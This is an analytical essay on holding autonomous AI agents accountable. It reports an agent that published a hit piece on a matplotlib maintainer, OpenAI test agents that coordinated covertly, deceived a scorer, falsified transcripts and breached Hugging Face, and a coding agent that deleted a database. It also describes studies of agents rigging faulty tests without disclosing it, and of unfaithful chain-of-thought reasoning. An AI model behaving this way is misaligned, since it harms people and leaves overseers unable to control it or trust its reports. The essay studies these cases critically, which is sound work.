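# Accountability for autonomous AI systems, and why artificial moral agents may fit it poorly

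## What accountability requires of the one held to account

Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator, an employer or a victim, and the forum can question the actor, judge it and impose consequences. People are often held to account in this way, and so are companies, which are artificial but can be sued and fined. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act with little human direction, are a newer candidate. When one does damage, it can be unclear whether the explanation should come from the software, the person who started it, or a firm that supplied part of it. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the software itself could ever be accountable, and much of their disagreement is about what accountability requires. An incident from February 2026 is a useful first example because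 its victim documented it closely.

### The matplotlib incident

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts, maintained by volunteers and downloaded about 130 million times a month. One of those volunteers, the engineer Scott Shambaugh (2026), gives the fullest account of the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts on the subject. Coding agents had been swamping the maintainers with poor contributions, so the project required a human to understand and vouch for any new code.

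An account under the name MJ Rathbun then submitted a change that, by its own measurement, made one operation 36 per cent faster. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI system a personality and let it act freely on their computers and the internet. Shambaugh closed the request. He explains in the second post that the maintainers had set the task aside to teach newcomers. They also later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having.

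In Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent listed what it did next. It looked up Shambaugh's record and found that he had made at least seven accepted performance improvements of the same type. Under the heading "Counterattack", it reported that it had written a blog post attacking him for gatekeeping, published it, and linked to it under the closed request. The post blamed the rejection on insecurity and prejudice, and Shambaugh found invented details in it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces the comment containing the link, which ended: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The same account later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

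For six days nobody admitted to running the agent. Activity data that Shambaugh published in the third post show that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that no human was steering the agent continuously, but weaker evidence that no human was steering it in the hour or two around the attack.

Then the person who set up the agent, whom Shambaugh calls the operator, came forward anonymously. Shambaugh quotes the operator's statement in the fourth post, and it describes a "social experiment". The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own work and blog about it. When the agent passed on other people's comments, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and claimed to have said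 only "you should act more professional" after the complaints arrived. The operator also shared SOUL.md, the file of plain-English instructions that set the agent's personality. It contains the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!", along with a rule against being "an asshole".

Shambaugh could verify little of this. He puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an AI. These are one victim's estimates, though careful ones. Which of them is true matters a good deal for accountability, because it changes what the operator has to answer for. Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose, since targeted harassment has become easy either way. The agent has since gone inactive, but the operator was still unnamed on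 9 March 2026, when Shambaugh gave Weiss an interview in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. He thought that finding a name would take a subpoena to GitHub, which hosts the code, and then another to an email provider, and that even this might fail.

### An actor and a forum

The definition at the top of this section comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007). Bovens wanted a way to test complaints that the European Union was unaccountable, so he kept the concept narrow. An actor has to explain and justify "his or her conduct" to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The pronouns fit the officials Bovens had in mind, but they also show that the definition assumes somebody who can explain their conduct.

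In the matplotlib incident, the forum was easy to identify. It consisted of Shambaugh, the other maintainers and a large online audience. They passed judgement but were divided, with about a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw taking the agent's side. It was not obvious whether questions should go to the agent, which was posting freely, or to the human, who was silent.

When Maranke Wieringa's 2020 review of research on algorithms applies Bovens's relation to software, the software becomes the thing to be explained, while the actors who must explain it are still people. This shift is easy to miss. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, a study of a Dutch court case, quotes a definition of algorithmic accountability in which "the topic of explanation and/or justification is an algorithmic system". *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), an interview study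 that also examines the matplotlib incident, summarises the idea as a duty on developers and users to explain the system's design, use and results. Accountability *for* a system in this sense requires nothing of the system itself. Accountability *of* a system, in which the software is the actor, is a much more demanding idea, and writers conflate the two.

Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, complains of exactly this looseness and borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron to tidy it up. Forensic accountability looks back at a bad event and asks who caused it, whether anyone did wrong, and what sanction or redress is due. It can bind people who have no agreement with each other, such as a noisy neighbour and the family next door. Agent accountability arises when a principal hands a task to someone else and then checks the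 work against agreed terms, as an employer does with an employee. ("Agent" here has its older meaning of one who acts for another, human or not.)

Lechterman gives the World Bank as an example of an institution that answers well to the governments that authorise it but badly to the people its decisions affect. The Rathbun agent's case was somewhat similar. It reported to its operator through messages and a blog, as instructed, but no arrangement entitled Shambaugh to a report.

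Lechterman also gives accountability a narrower role than many of its advocates do. In this view, its main use is to check compliance with standards that people have already settled, and it cannot supply those standards. The matplotlib project had a settled rule about human contributors, but there was much less agreement about what an agent may publish about a named stranger.

### Five things that "responsible" can mean

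Shambaugh wrote that in theory whoever deployed an agent is responsible for what it does. That sentence could make at least five different claims.

Causal responsibility, the weakest kind, means only that someone or something contributed to the outcome. The agent's posting helped cause the damage, and so did the operator's decision to run the agent. Shambaugh's closing of the request was also a cause, but hardly anyone would think he owes an apology.

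Attributability is a closer tie, in which the action expresses the actor's own aims or character. Here it depends on who wrote the line "Don't stand down" in the agent's SOUL.md file. If the operator wrote it, the agent got its combative streak from the operator. But OpenClaw agents can edit the file themselves, and the operator claimed not to know when the line was added.

A person is answerable for an action when others can properly ask them for the reasons behind it. The operator is answerable for leaving the agent running for six days after the attack but, as Shambaugh points out, never explains why in their statement. When people call someone unaccountable, they often mean that the person is answerable but gives no answer.

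An agent is blameworthy when it is a fitting target of resentment, censure or punishment. An operator who ordered the attack would deserve blame for malice, and one who merely dismissed every message might deserve it for carelessness. A commenter under the fourth post mocked inattention as the excuse of someone who pulls a trigger without looking. But blame does not follow automatically from attributability. Lechterman, drawing on the philosopher Gary Watson, describes a victim of long psychological trauma who commits a crime with ill intent. The act is that person's own, but full blame seems unfair.

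Liability, the last of these, is a legal duty to pay or to suffer a penalty, and it can exist without moral blame. If the post had been libellous, Shambaugh could have sued the operator for damages. He called it defamatory in February, but in his March interview with Weiss he no longer thought it libellous. He thought that the false parts had not materially harmed his reputation, and that the true part, that he had rejected a contributor because it was an AI, would be damning only if the contributor had been a person. So the operator may well be blameworthy but owe no damages.

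### Which thing acted, and which people stood behind it

The word "AI" is similarly ambiguous, since it can refer to a model, an instance or an agent. A model is a trained network. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and memory, and a popular model can have many instances at once. An AI agent is an instance with tools and accounts that let it act.

Even these terms don't quite fit the matplotlib incident. The operator switched between several models from several providers, so no single network was the author throughout the agent's lifetime. The only things that lasted from one session to the next were a virtual machine, a set of accounts and some text files, which are described in SOUL.md as the agent's memory. Shambaugh doubts that the agent would have counted as the same entity if the operator had rewritten its personality.

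On the human side, the developer is the firm that makes the model, the deployer is the firm that builds it into a service, and the user is the person who gives it a task. When a customer asks an airline's chatbot about a refund, these are normally three separate parties. The Rathbun operator was both deployer and user, and the volunteers and companies behind OpenClaw do not clearly fit any of the three roles. The roles are also confused in the AI Incident Database's entry for the case, *Incident 1373*, which records the underlying model as unknown and lists both an "unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun" and MJ Rathbun as alleged deployers. The agent made a similar mistake in a comment that Shambaugh quotes, giving its own account name as that of the operator who had deployed it.

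### What "artificial moral agent" has meant

An artificial moral agent is an artificial system that acts on moral considerations. Authors disagree about whether it must also be able to bear responsibility, and two older works show the range of views.

James Moor's *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006) describes four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose work has morally significant effects. Moor's example is the robot camel jockey, which replaced enslaved boys in Qatar. An implicit ethical agent is designed to behave well without representing ethics, like a cash machine that reliably pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and works out what to do from them. A full ethical agent does this too, can justify its judgements, and has the consciousness, intentionality and free will we ordinarily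 credit to adult humans.

On Moor's scale, the Rathbun agent clearly had ethical impact. Its posts also made moral arguments about prejudice and discrimination, which suggest but don't prove that it was an explicit ethical agent. Moral considerations must shape what an explicit ethical agent does, and a program can produce moral vocabulary without such considerations shaping its actions.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require less of a moral agent in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They say an agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its environment act on each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its own state without an outside stimulus; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which it changes state. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, whether or not it has consciousness or free will. Whether something has the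 three properties depends on the level of description, so a program that seems to adapt when watched from outside may seem to follow fixed rules to someone reading its code. Viewed from outside, the Rathbun agent would probably meet these conditions. It replied to comments, worked from reminders it had set for itself, and had permission to rewrite the file that governed its behaviour.

Passing this test does not make a system responsible. Lechterman reports that Floridi and Sanders compare AI with animals. In their view, AI lacks the intentional states that responsibility requires, but it can be accountable because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. By contrast, Watson and David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, hold that nobody can be accountable for something without first being responsible for it.

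Lechterman groups Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) with Floridi and Sanders because Nissenbaum also allows accountability without responsibility. The similarity is limited, because in Nissenbaum's cases a boss or owner has to answer for what their subordinate, pet or machine has done, whereas Floridi and Sanders would hold the machine itself to account. Nissenbaum's argument therefore supports holding the operator accountable but does not yet give a reason to hold the artificial agent accountable.

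Deleting a program is a consequence, but Bovens also requires the actor to explain and justify its conduct. A system that meets Floridi and Sanders's criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability will not necessarily be able to do so. A thermostat with a learning function, for example, might meet all three criteria without being able to explain or justify what it does.

### The requirements

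An actor must meet six conditions for the full accountability process to work on it, from the first question to the final payment.

1. The forum can pick the actor out from everything else that contributed to the harm. In February 2026 the public could name an account, but no person and no model.
2. The actor can give an account, meaning that it can reply to questions with what it did and its reasons for doing it.
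3. The actor can be at fault. It can fall short of a standard that applied to it, which in law often involves a mental element (intention, knowledge or recklessness) or a failure to take reasonable care.
4. The actor can deserve blame, so that resentment or censure would be a fitting response to it and more than a relief to the people who feel it.
5. A sanction can reach the actor, in the sense that what the forum does to it counts as a penalty or changes how it behaves.
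6. The actor can pay for repair, which usually takes money, property or insurance.

A forum does not always need all six requirements. Someone in Shambaugh's position might be content with a correction and an honest explanation, and not want punishment. Lawmakers and courts also drop requirements deliberately. Under strict liability, a party must pay for a harm even if nobody shows that it meant the harm or was careless, so fault and blame are not required. The claimant still has to find that party, and the party must be able to pay.

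## Finding out which system acted, and for whom

Before a forum can question anyone about a harm, it has to know who acted. With people this is a matter of evidence. Witnesses and cameras may fail to show who broke a window, but a particular person broke it, and that person was in one place at the time and will be the same person at the trial. Companies have no bodies, so a public register identifies them instead. It gives each company an address where a claimant can deliver papers and a number that stays the same even if the staff, directors and owners all change.

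AI agents have no bodies, and nobody keeps a general register of them. An instance of a model can start copies of itself, give them work, combine their results and shut them down. One task may use models from several firms, and even a single conversation with a chatbot can move between chips in different parts of the world. Evidence can go missing here too, but even people who had all of it might disagree about how many actors there were.

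### Counting the actors in a home network

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. The Claude app on someone's phone offers to speed up a slow internet connection, and the user taps "Yes". The Claude agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7, and sends out a cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents. The household's Alexa coordinates with them. Three months later, two FBI agents knock at the door because the home network has been using other people's networks without permission, including a defence contractor's.

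The user asks Claude to investigate. Claude reports that the Qwens had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service with its own AI systems, and that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the connections. Nobody acknowledges that Claude as theirs, and the Qwens shut down months ago. Alexa, Claude and GPT all insist they stayed within the user's instructions. The FBI agents call what happened a felony, though a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody had the necessary intent.

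If we count the AI actors in this story by model, there are three (Claude, GPT-7 and Qwen), plus whatever runs Alexa and MeshBoost. This count is easy to make, but it treats the unclaimed Claude, the user's own Claudes and every other Claude in the world as one actor.

Counting by instance gives 18 Claudes, the original and 17 copies. Alexa and the GPT-7 modules, Qwens and MeshBoost systems bring the total to at least 25. This separates the suspects, but some of them no longer exist. It may also divide one joint effort into many small contributions, none of which looks very bad by itself.

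If we count actors by shared goal, there might be only one, provided everything involved was working towards a faster connection for this user. There are two or more if MeshBoost's systems or the unclaimed Claude were working for someone else. Nobody in the story can observe the goals, so we can't tell from it which count is right.

Arbel and colleagues also describe a version with a culprit. One user breaks the safety restrictions on a single instance of GPT-7 and tells it to take over home networks. GPT-7 then starts fifteen instances of Qwen, which set a trap for an innocent instance of Claude. There are three actors if we count by model, seventeen by instance and two by goal. Only the count by goal groups all the wrongdoers together and separates them from the Claude instance they tricked.

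### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity, which serve different purposes. Thin identity ties every action by an AI system to a human principal, much as "know your customer" rules make banks link each transaction to an identifiable person. For thin identity, it doesn't matter whether the home network contained three actors or 25, so long as each action leads back to the right human. Without it, nobody can begin to ask whether a user was careless, and a regulator who licensed agents for medicine or finance could not tell licensed agents from unlicensed ones.

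An AI agent can be hard to identify both because information is missing and because people conceal it. Someone who wants to avoid being traced can start another instance, which is far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company. Even well-meaning users have a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace, since they risk liability merely by running one.

Thick identity identifies lasting units among the AI systems themselves, each with stable and coherent goals, so that the law could direct consequences at the unit that misbehaved. The paper's example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her property so that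 no court can seize it. To deter the twins, the law has to treat them as two agents in the first situation and as one in the second. Having separate bodies therefore doesn't settle how many agents there are, and by the same reasoning, neither does the number of AI instances.

Some policies already depend on an answer. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk that a model will evade their control. It does not specify how to attribute an evasion when the model has millions of instances, some of which start others. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has promised to preserve its models' weights, partly because models have acted to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this will help only if the weights are the unit that has the goals. If each conversation is a separate agent, keeping the weights does little for the agent whose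 conversation ends.

### Whether finding the human is enough

Many lawyers would be content with thin identity. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin, who wrote in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) that the key question is "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings" when AI systems bring benefits or injuries. His premise was that the law does not treat AI agents as having rights or responsibilities. Ryan Calo argued the same year that pretending the robots of the day had anything like intent would achieve little. On this view, counting the AI actors in the home network is useful only for finding the user, the developers and the people behind MeshBoost, so that a court can divide the loss among them.

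Arbel and colleagues think this will leave too much harm undeterred. Some principals will be abroad, dead or unable to pay. More importantly, a principal who can pay may have had no practical way to prevent the harm. They imagine that a Wal-Mart employee goes on a killing spree, and that the law can hold Wal-Mart liable but not the employee. Wal-Mart should be liable if a manager ordered the killings, or if better hiring or supervision would easily have prevented them. Often, though, the company could not have known, because it can't watch every employee all the time. The employee knows their own plans and can easily prevent the killings by not committing them.

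On this view, AI agents are in the employee's position. An agent's goals come from its training, the developer's instructions, the user's request and the circumstances it meets, and no human fully knows or controls the result. The user also cannot check every step without losing most of the benefit of delegating. This is why, on the same view, the law must be able to act on the agent as well as on the people behind it.

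I find the comparison convincing about the limits of supervision, but it assumes a good deal about the thing supervised.

Wal-Mart's employee already had a thick identity before being hired, with a body, a bank account and liberty to lose, whereas an AI agent has only what its principal gives it. Wal-Mart also didn't make its employee, but a developer makes the model and can retrain it, and a user can decline to run it. Balkin could therefore accept everything said about the rampage and still answer that the remedy for an unpredictable agent is more pressure on the people who choose to release it. Calo's remark is less convincing now that agents make long chains of decisions that no human reviews, although this doesn't establish intent.

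Both sides need thin identity. In July 2026 it was hard to establish, even though the principal was a large company with every means of finding out.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company referred to an "attacker" without naming a suspect, and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It did not know which model the agents ran on, and wrongly supposed that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken or a freely downloadable one without restrictions.

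OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's later technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 19 July connected with an internal test of its models' hacking ability, but nobody yet linked this to Hugging Face. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and they alerted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. It also reported that the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers had turned up in its investigation.

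In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls the exchange about the credentials his favourite detail. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and that it had been testing them with some safeguards reduced. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that this came five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

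OpenAI could have known sooner. According to its technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and responders traced an alert on 27 June to a similar board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that researchers had traced activity against Hugging Face in May to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's report also describes agents using exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, though the company found no evidence linking this to the July breach.

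Establishing thin identity therefore took a few days, and it depended on two companies investigating at the same time and comparing their findings. A principal who preferred to stay hidden would not have shared what it knew.

Thick identity was much harder to establish. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

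That is about 700 actors if we count instances, but only two if we count models. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. If we count by goal, there is a case for only one actor, because many agents were trying to deceive the test's automated scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the others. But the agents had different tasks and sometimes came into conflict, so that case is far from conclusive.

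It is also hard to identify a single agent that led the others. METR estimates that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and the agents that accepted them often passed work on to others. But by the time of the attack, that agent's share of assignments had fallen and other coordinators had become more active.

The agents chose their own names, which confused the investigators. Two agents with the same task both used the name PHASEONE with different endings, and the investigators thought the word meant a stage in a project until their third visit to OpenAI. The transcripts were not wholly reliable either, because the agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of them. The falsified entries that METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The investigators also had far too much material for three people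 to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR acknowledges that it might not have noticed if the model had lied.

All this was done with OpenAI's cooperation, six days on its premises and about $400,000 in free computing credits, none of which someone in Shambaugh's position could expect.

### Identifiers and logs

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each instance of an AI system an identifier, much like an aircraft's registration mark, along with information that people dealing with the instance can look up. Arbel and colleagues say proposals like this could solve the thin problem but not the thick one. They propose a new kind of company, run by AI systems and owned by humans, which is meant to solve both.

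In the matplotlib incident, an identifier that led to the operator would have let Shambaugh put his questions to a person on the first day, without having to think about subpoenas. An identifier that led only to a model would have been nearly useless, since the operator switched between several models and the firms behind them had not set the agent its task. Someone would also have had to make the operator use an identifier. People run OpenClaw on their own computers, so the pressure would have to come from sites like GitHub refusing agents without identifiers, and an agent could still try to pass as a human.

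Shambaugh needed a log to find out whether the operator ordered the attack, because an identifier would not have shown this. Preferably, the log would have had a cryptographic signature, so that any later change could be detected. Without such a log, he could only estimate the odds. It could have shown what the operator told the agent before the post went up, and whether the operator or the agent added "Don't stand down" to SOUL.md.

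A signature shows that nobody has altered a log entry since it was made, but not that the entry was true. Some of the transcripts in the Hugging Face case were already false when the system recorded them, and signing them would not have shown that they were false. Somebody also has to keep the log and hand it over. If the only copy had been on the operator's machine, an anonymous operator could have deleted it.

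### The bills of 2026

Two bills in the US Congress would encourage or require some of these measures. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for organisations that deploy agents, covering tamper-proof logs and a continuous inventory of an organisation's agents. Gottheimer said the aim was to help companies find the agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them". The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal contractors would face pressure to meet them.

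This would probably not have helped Shambaugh. As far as anyone knows, the operator was a private individual, not an organisation with an inventory to keep. Even if the operator had volunteered to follow the standards, the inventory would have been a record for the operator, who already knew whose agent it was. The logs would have been more useful, if Shambaugh could have obtained them.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is mainly about competition. Warner published a draft in June, before the breach, and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI came forward. It would require large online platforms to admit agents that act for their users, and in return the agents would have to meet duties of loyalty and security. According to his office's summary, the bill would create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, and agents would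 have to make clear to other websites that they have valid authorisation.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the register would list agent providers, who would also have to keep auditable records in real time. NIST would identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and actions. But the bill leaves open who bears the loss when a properly verified agent does something its user never authorised. It also does not cover agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user.

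It is unclear whether GitHub would count as a covered platform, or who would register on behalf of OpenClaw. If someone had registered and the Rathbun agent had used the official route, GitHub might have been able to confirm that a real user had authorised it, but the public register would have named the provider, not the operator. The agent also had an ordinary GitHub account, so it had little reason to use the official route.

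Warner's bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine reviewed it, after METR's late-August report. Axios noted in September that other AI bills had made little progress in the current Congress. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Neither bill tries to establish thick identity, and the Rathbun agent shows how awkward that would be. An identifier attached to its GitHub account would have stayed the same through every change of model, which is enough to find the operator. But if the operator had replaced SOUL.md the morning after the attack, the same identifier would have belonged to an agent with a different personality and perhaps different goals. It is doubtful whether penalizing that agent would have penalized the one that wrote the post.

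## Getting an explanation from the system itself

Once a forum has found an actor, it can ask for an explanation. The explanation counts as an account only if it is true, gives the reasons the actor acted on, and commits the actor to something afterwards, such as repairing the damage or not doing the same thing again. Security camera footage can show what happened, but it can't provide the reasons or the commitment that an answerable actor must give.

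Two recent incidents suggest that this requirement is harder for an AI system to meet than it looks, even though language models will explain themselves whenever anyone asks.

### A confession and two apologies

In April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took about nine seconds. The fullest news account is Leib's (2026) *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, for ABC News. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, confronted the agent and then published its reply. The agent apparently quoted one of its own rules, which forbade guessing, and wrote "that's exactly what I did". It had assumed that the deletion would affect only a test environment, and it added, "I didn't verify."

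Some of this is easy to check, because a log would show whether the agent ran any test before deleting. But a list of commands can't show whether it "guessed", because that depends on what happened inside the model.

The parts of the confession that Leib quotes are also incomplete. They show that the agent was careless, but not that a missing safeguard let it delete the database. Railway, which hosted the database, explained that the agent had a token with full permissions and had used an old route that lacked the usual delay on deletions. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, adds that the agent had found the token in an unrelated file. Railway recovered the data and added the delay.

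Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a worse case. In late December 2025 it generated and posted a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, reported for the Associated Press that Grok was producing many such images of women and children and that governments around the world had protested. Newsweek ran a headline saying that Grok had apologised.

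Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reports that Grok wrote the apology, which expressed deep regret, after a user of X told it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Another request, for "a defiant non-apology", produced a note that dismissed the image as "just pixels". The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* describes the first request as a demand for a "sincere apology", but agrees that it came from a user.

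The heartfelt version also stated that xAI was reviewing the matter. Techdirt found no evidence that xAI thought anything had failed. It cites a WIRED review that, days later, counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes. According to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, the company's only answer to Reuters was an automatic message reading "Legacy Media Lies".

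Crane was at least the injured party, and he was asking about something the agent had just done. The Grok user chose the tone of the answer in advance, so the answer is evidence of very little beyond what the user wanted.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems a better place to look for reasons than an explanation produced afterwards. Researchers usually test it by planting a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the hint changes the model's answer. If it does, an accurate chain of thought should mention the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts experiments up to 2025, including one by Anthropic on reasoning models, in which models frequently followed hints without mentioning them.

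Newer results are better but very uneven. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested twelve models and found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. The rate was 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because another AI model did the grading, and a second grading method raised the DeepSeek model's score to 97.6 per cent while lowering another model's from 81.0 to 71.9. An average of about 70 per cent is too high for a forum to ignore these explanations, but a forum that has only the text can't tell whether it is reading one of the other 30 per cent.

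Hint tests are also artificial, because the researchers already know the cause they are looking for. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviour that turned up in ordinary conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of two parameters, "max" and "min", had caused the mistake. When the investigators renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

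Karvonen and colleagues had an AI investigator write an explanation for each behaviour in their study. They found these explanations "often compelling" but expected many to be partly wrong, so they scored predictions only against the measured effect of each edit. In reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even with access to the chain of thought.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways a chain of thought can mislead. The model may settle on an answer first and then produce a justification for it. It may need to generate the text to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. No single test detects all three, and no leading developer reports a set of tests that does.

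*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) goes further and argues that the chain of thought is text that accompanies the model's computation, not the reasoning itself, and that the model contains no reasons in sentence form for the text to copy. This seems too strong as a practical guide. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, so a chain of thought is probably more trustworthy for a long, difficult plan than for a quick decision.

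A model's chain of thought may be getting less trustworthy. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its chain of thought. Davies and Bearman also report that the model can do more tasks without any chain of thought and has more control over what it writes there. A model would probably need that control to conceal anything, but having it doesn't prove that the model is concealing something.

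People also invent reasons for their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right but gave other reasons for their choice, and nearly all of them denied that position had mattered. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice the switch, and many explained a choice they hadn't made.

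So a mismatch between stated and real reasons can't by itself disqualify AI systems from giving accounts, or it would disqualify people as well. The experiments on people and AI systems are too different to show which has the worse mismatch. But a reason can bind the person who gives it, even if they invented it. If a manager claims to have turned down an applicant for lack of experience, colleagues can hold the manager to that reason when the next applicant arrives.

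### Whether a model can report its own states

A chain of thought could be unfaithful even if the model had some access to its own workings. Researchers test for such access with concept injection. They add to the model's internal processing a pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as a particular word, then ask the model whether it notices anything. Because the researchers added the pattern, they know the right answer.

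*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes answer questions about their internal states accurately, but that their apparent introspection is often an illusion. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a stricter test. The researchers injected a concept during the first exchange and removed it before asking their question in the second. The transcript was the same with or without the injection, so the model could not work out the answer by rereading it. Under some prompts, its answers still carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one.

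These results establish introspection only in a narrow sense, and in a setting unlike any in ordinary use. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four criteria for an introspective report, which are also a useful standard for confessions. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. That dependence must be internal, which rules out inferring the state from earlier output. Finally, the model must form a representation of the state and base the report on that, rather than translate the state directly into words.

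The PocketOS confession probably fails the third of these. The agent's commands would normally still have been in its context when Crane confronted it, and anyone who read them, including a different model, could have written that the agent guessed and didn't verify. The confession may be true, but it shows no knowledge that an outsider with the log would lack, and such knowledge is the main reason to ask an actor instead of a bystander.

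### Whether agents admit misconduct

An agent could also know that it had broken a rule and leave this out of its report. Ozer and Nti (2026) tested this in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* with 20 small programming tasks. Each task came with a written specification and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the agent had to write a function that recognises palindromes, but one test required the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". No honest solution could pass every test, so an honest agent would leave the faulty test failing and tell the user.

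Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent, usually by a trick that made the faulty test pass. These three models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95 per cent of episodes, but clearly disclosed it to the user in 27 per cent.

*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026), a larger study, used the same tasks on 44 versions of six model families and found cheating in 64 per cent of 2,640 episodes. Ozer and colleagues calculate that the model version explained 44 per cent of the variation in cheating, while the task and the pressure on the agent explained only 5 per cent. The two studies share some data, so they do not independently confirm each other.

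Ozer and Nti measured what agents volunteered in a final report, whereas a court would question them directly. Direct questions might well produce more admissions, but the Grok case makes it hard to be confident that all of them would be true.

### What an apology commits anyone to

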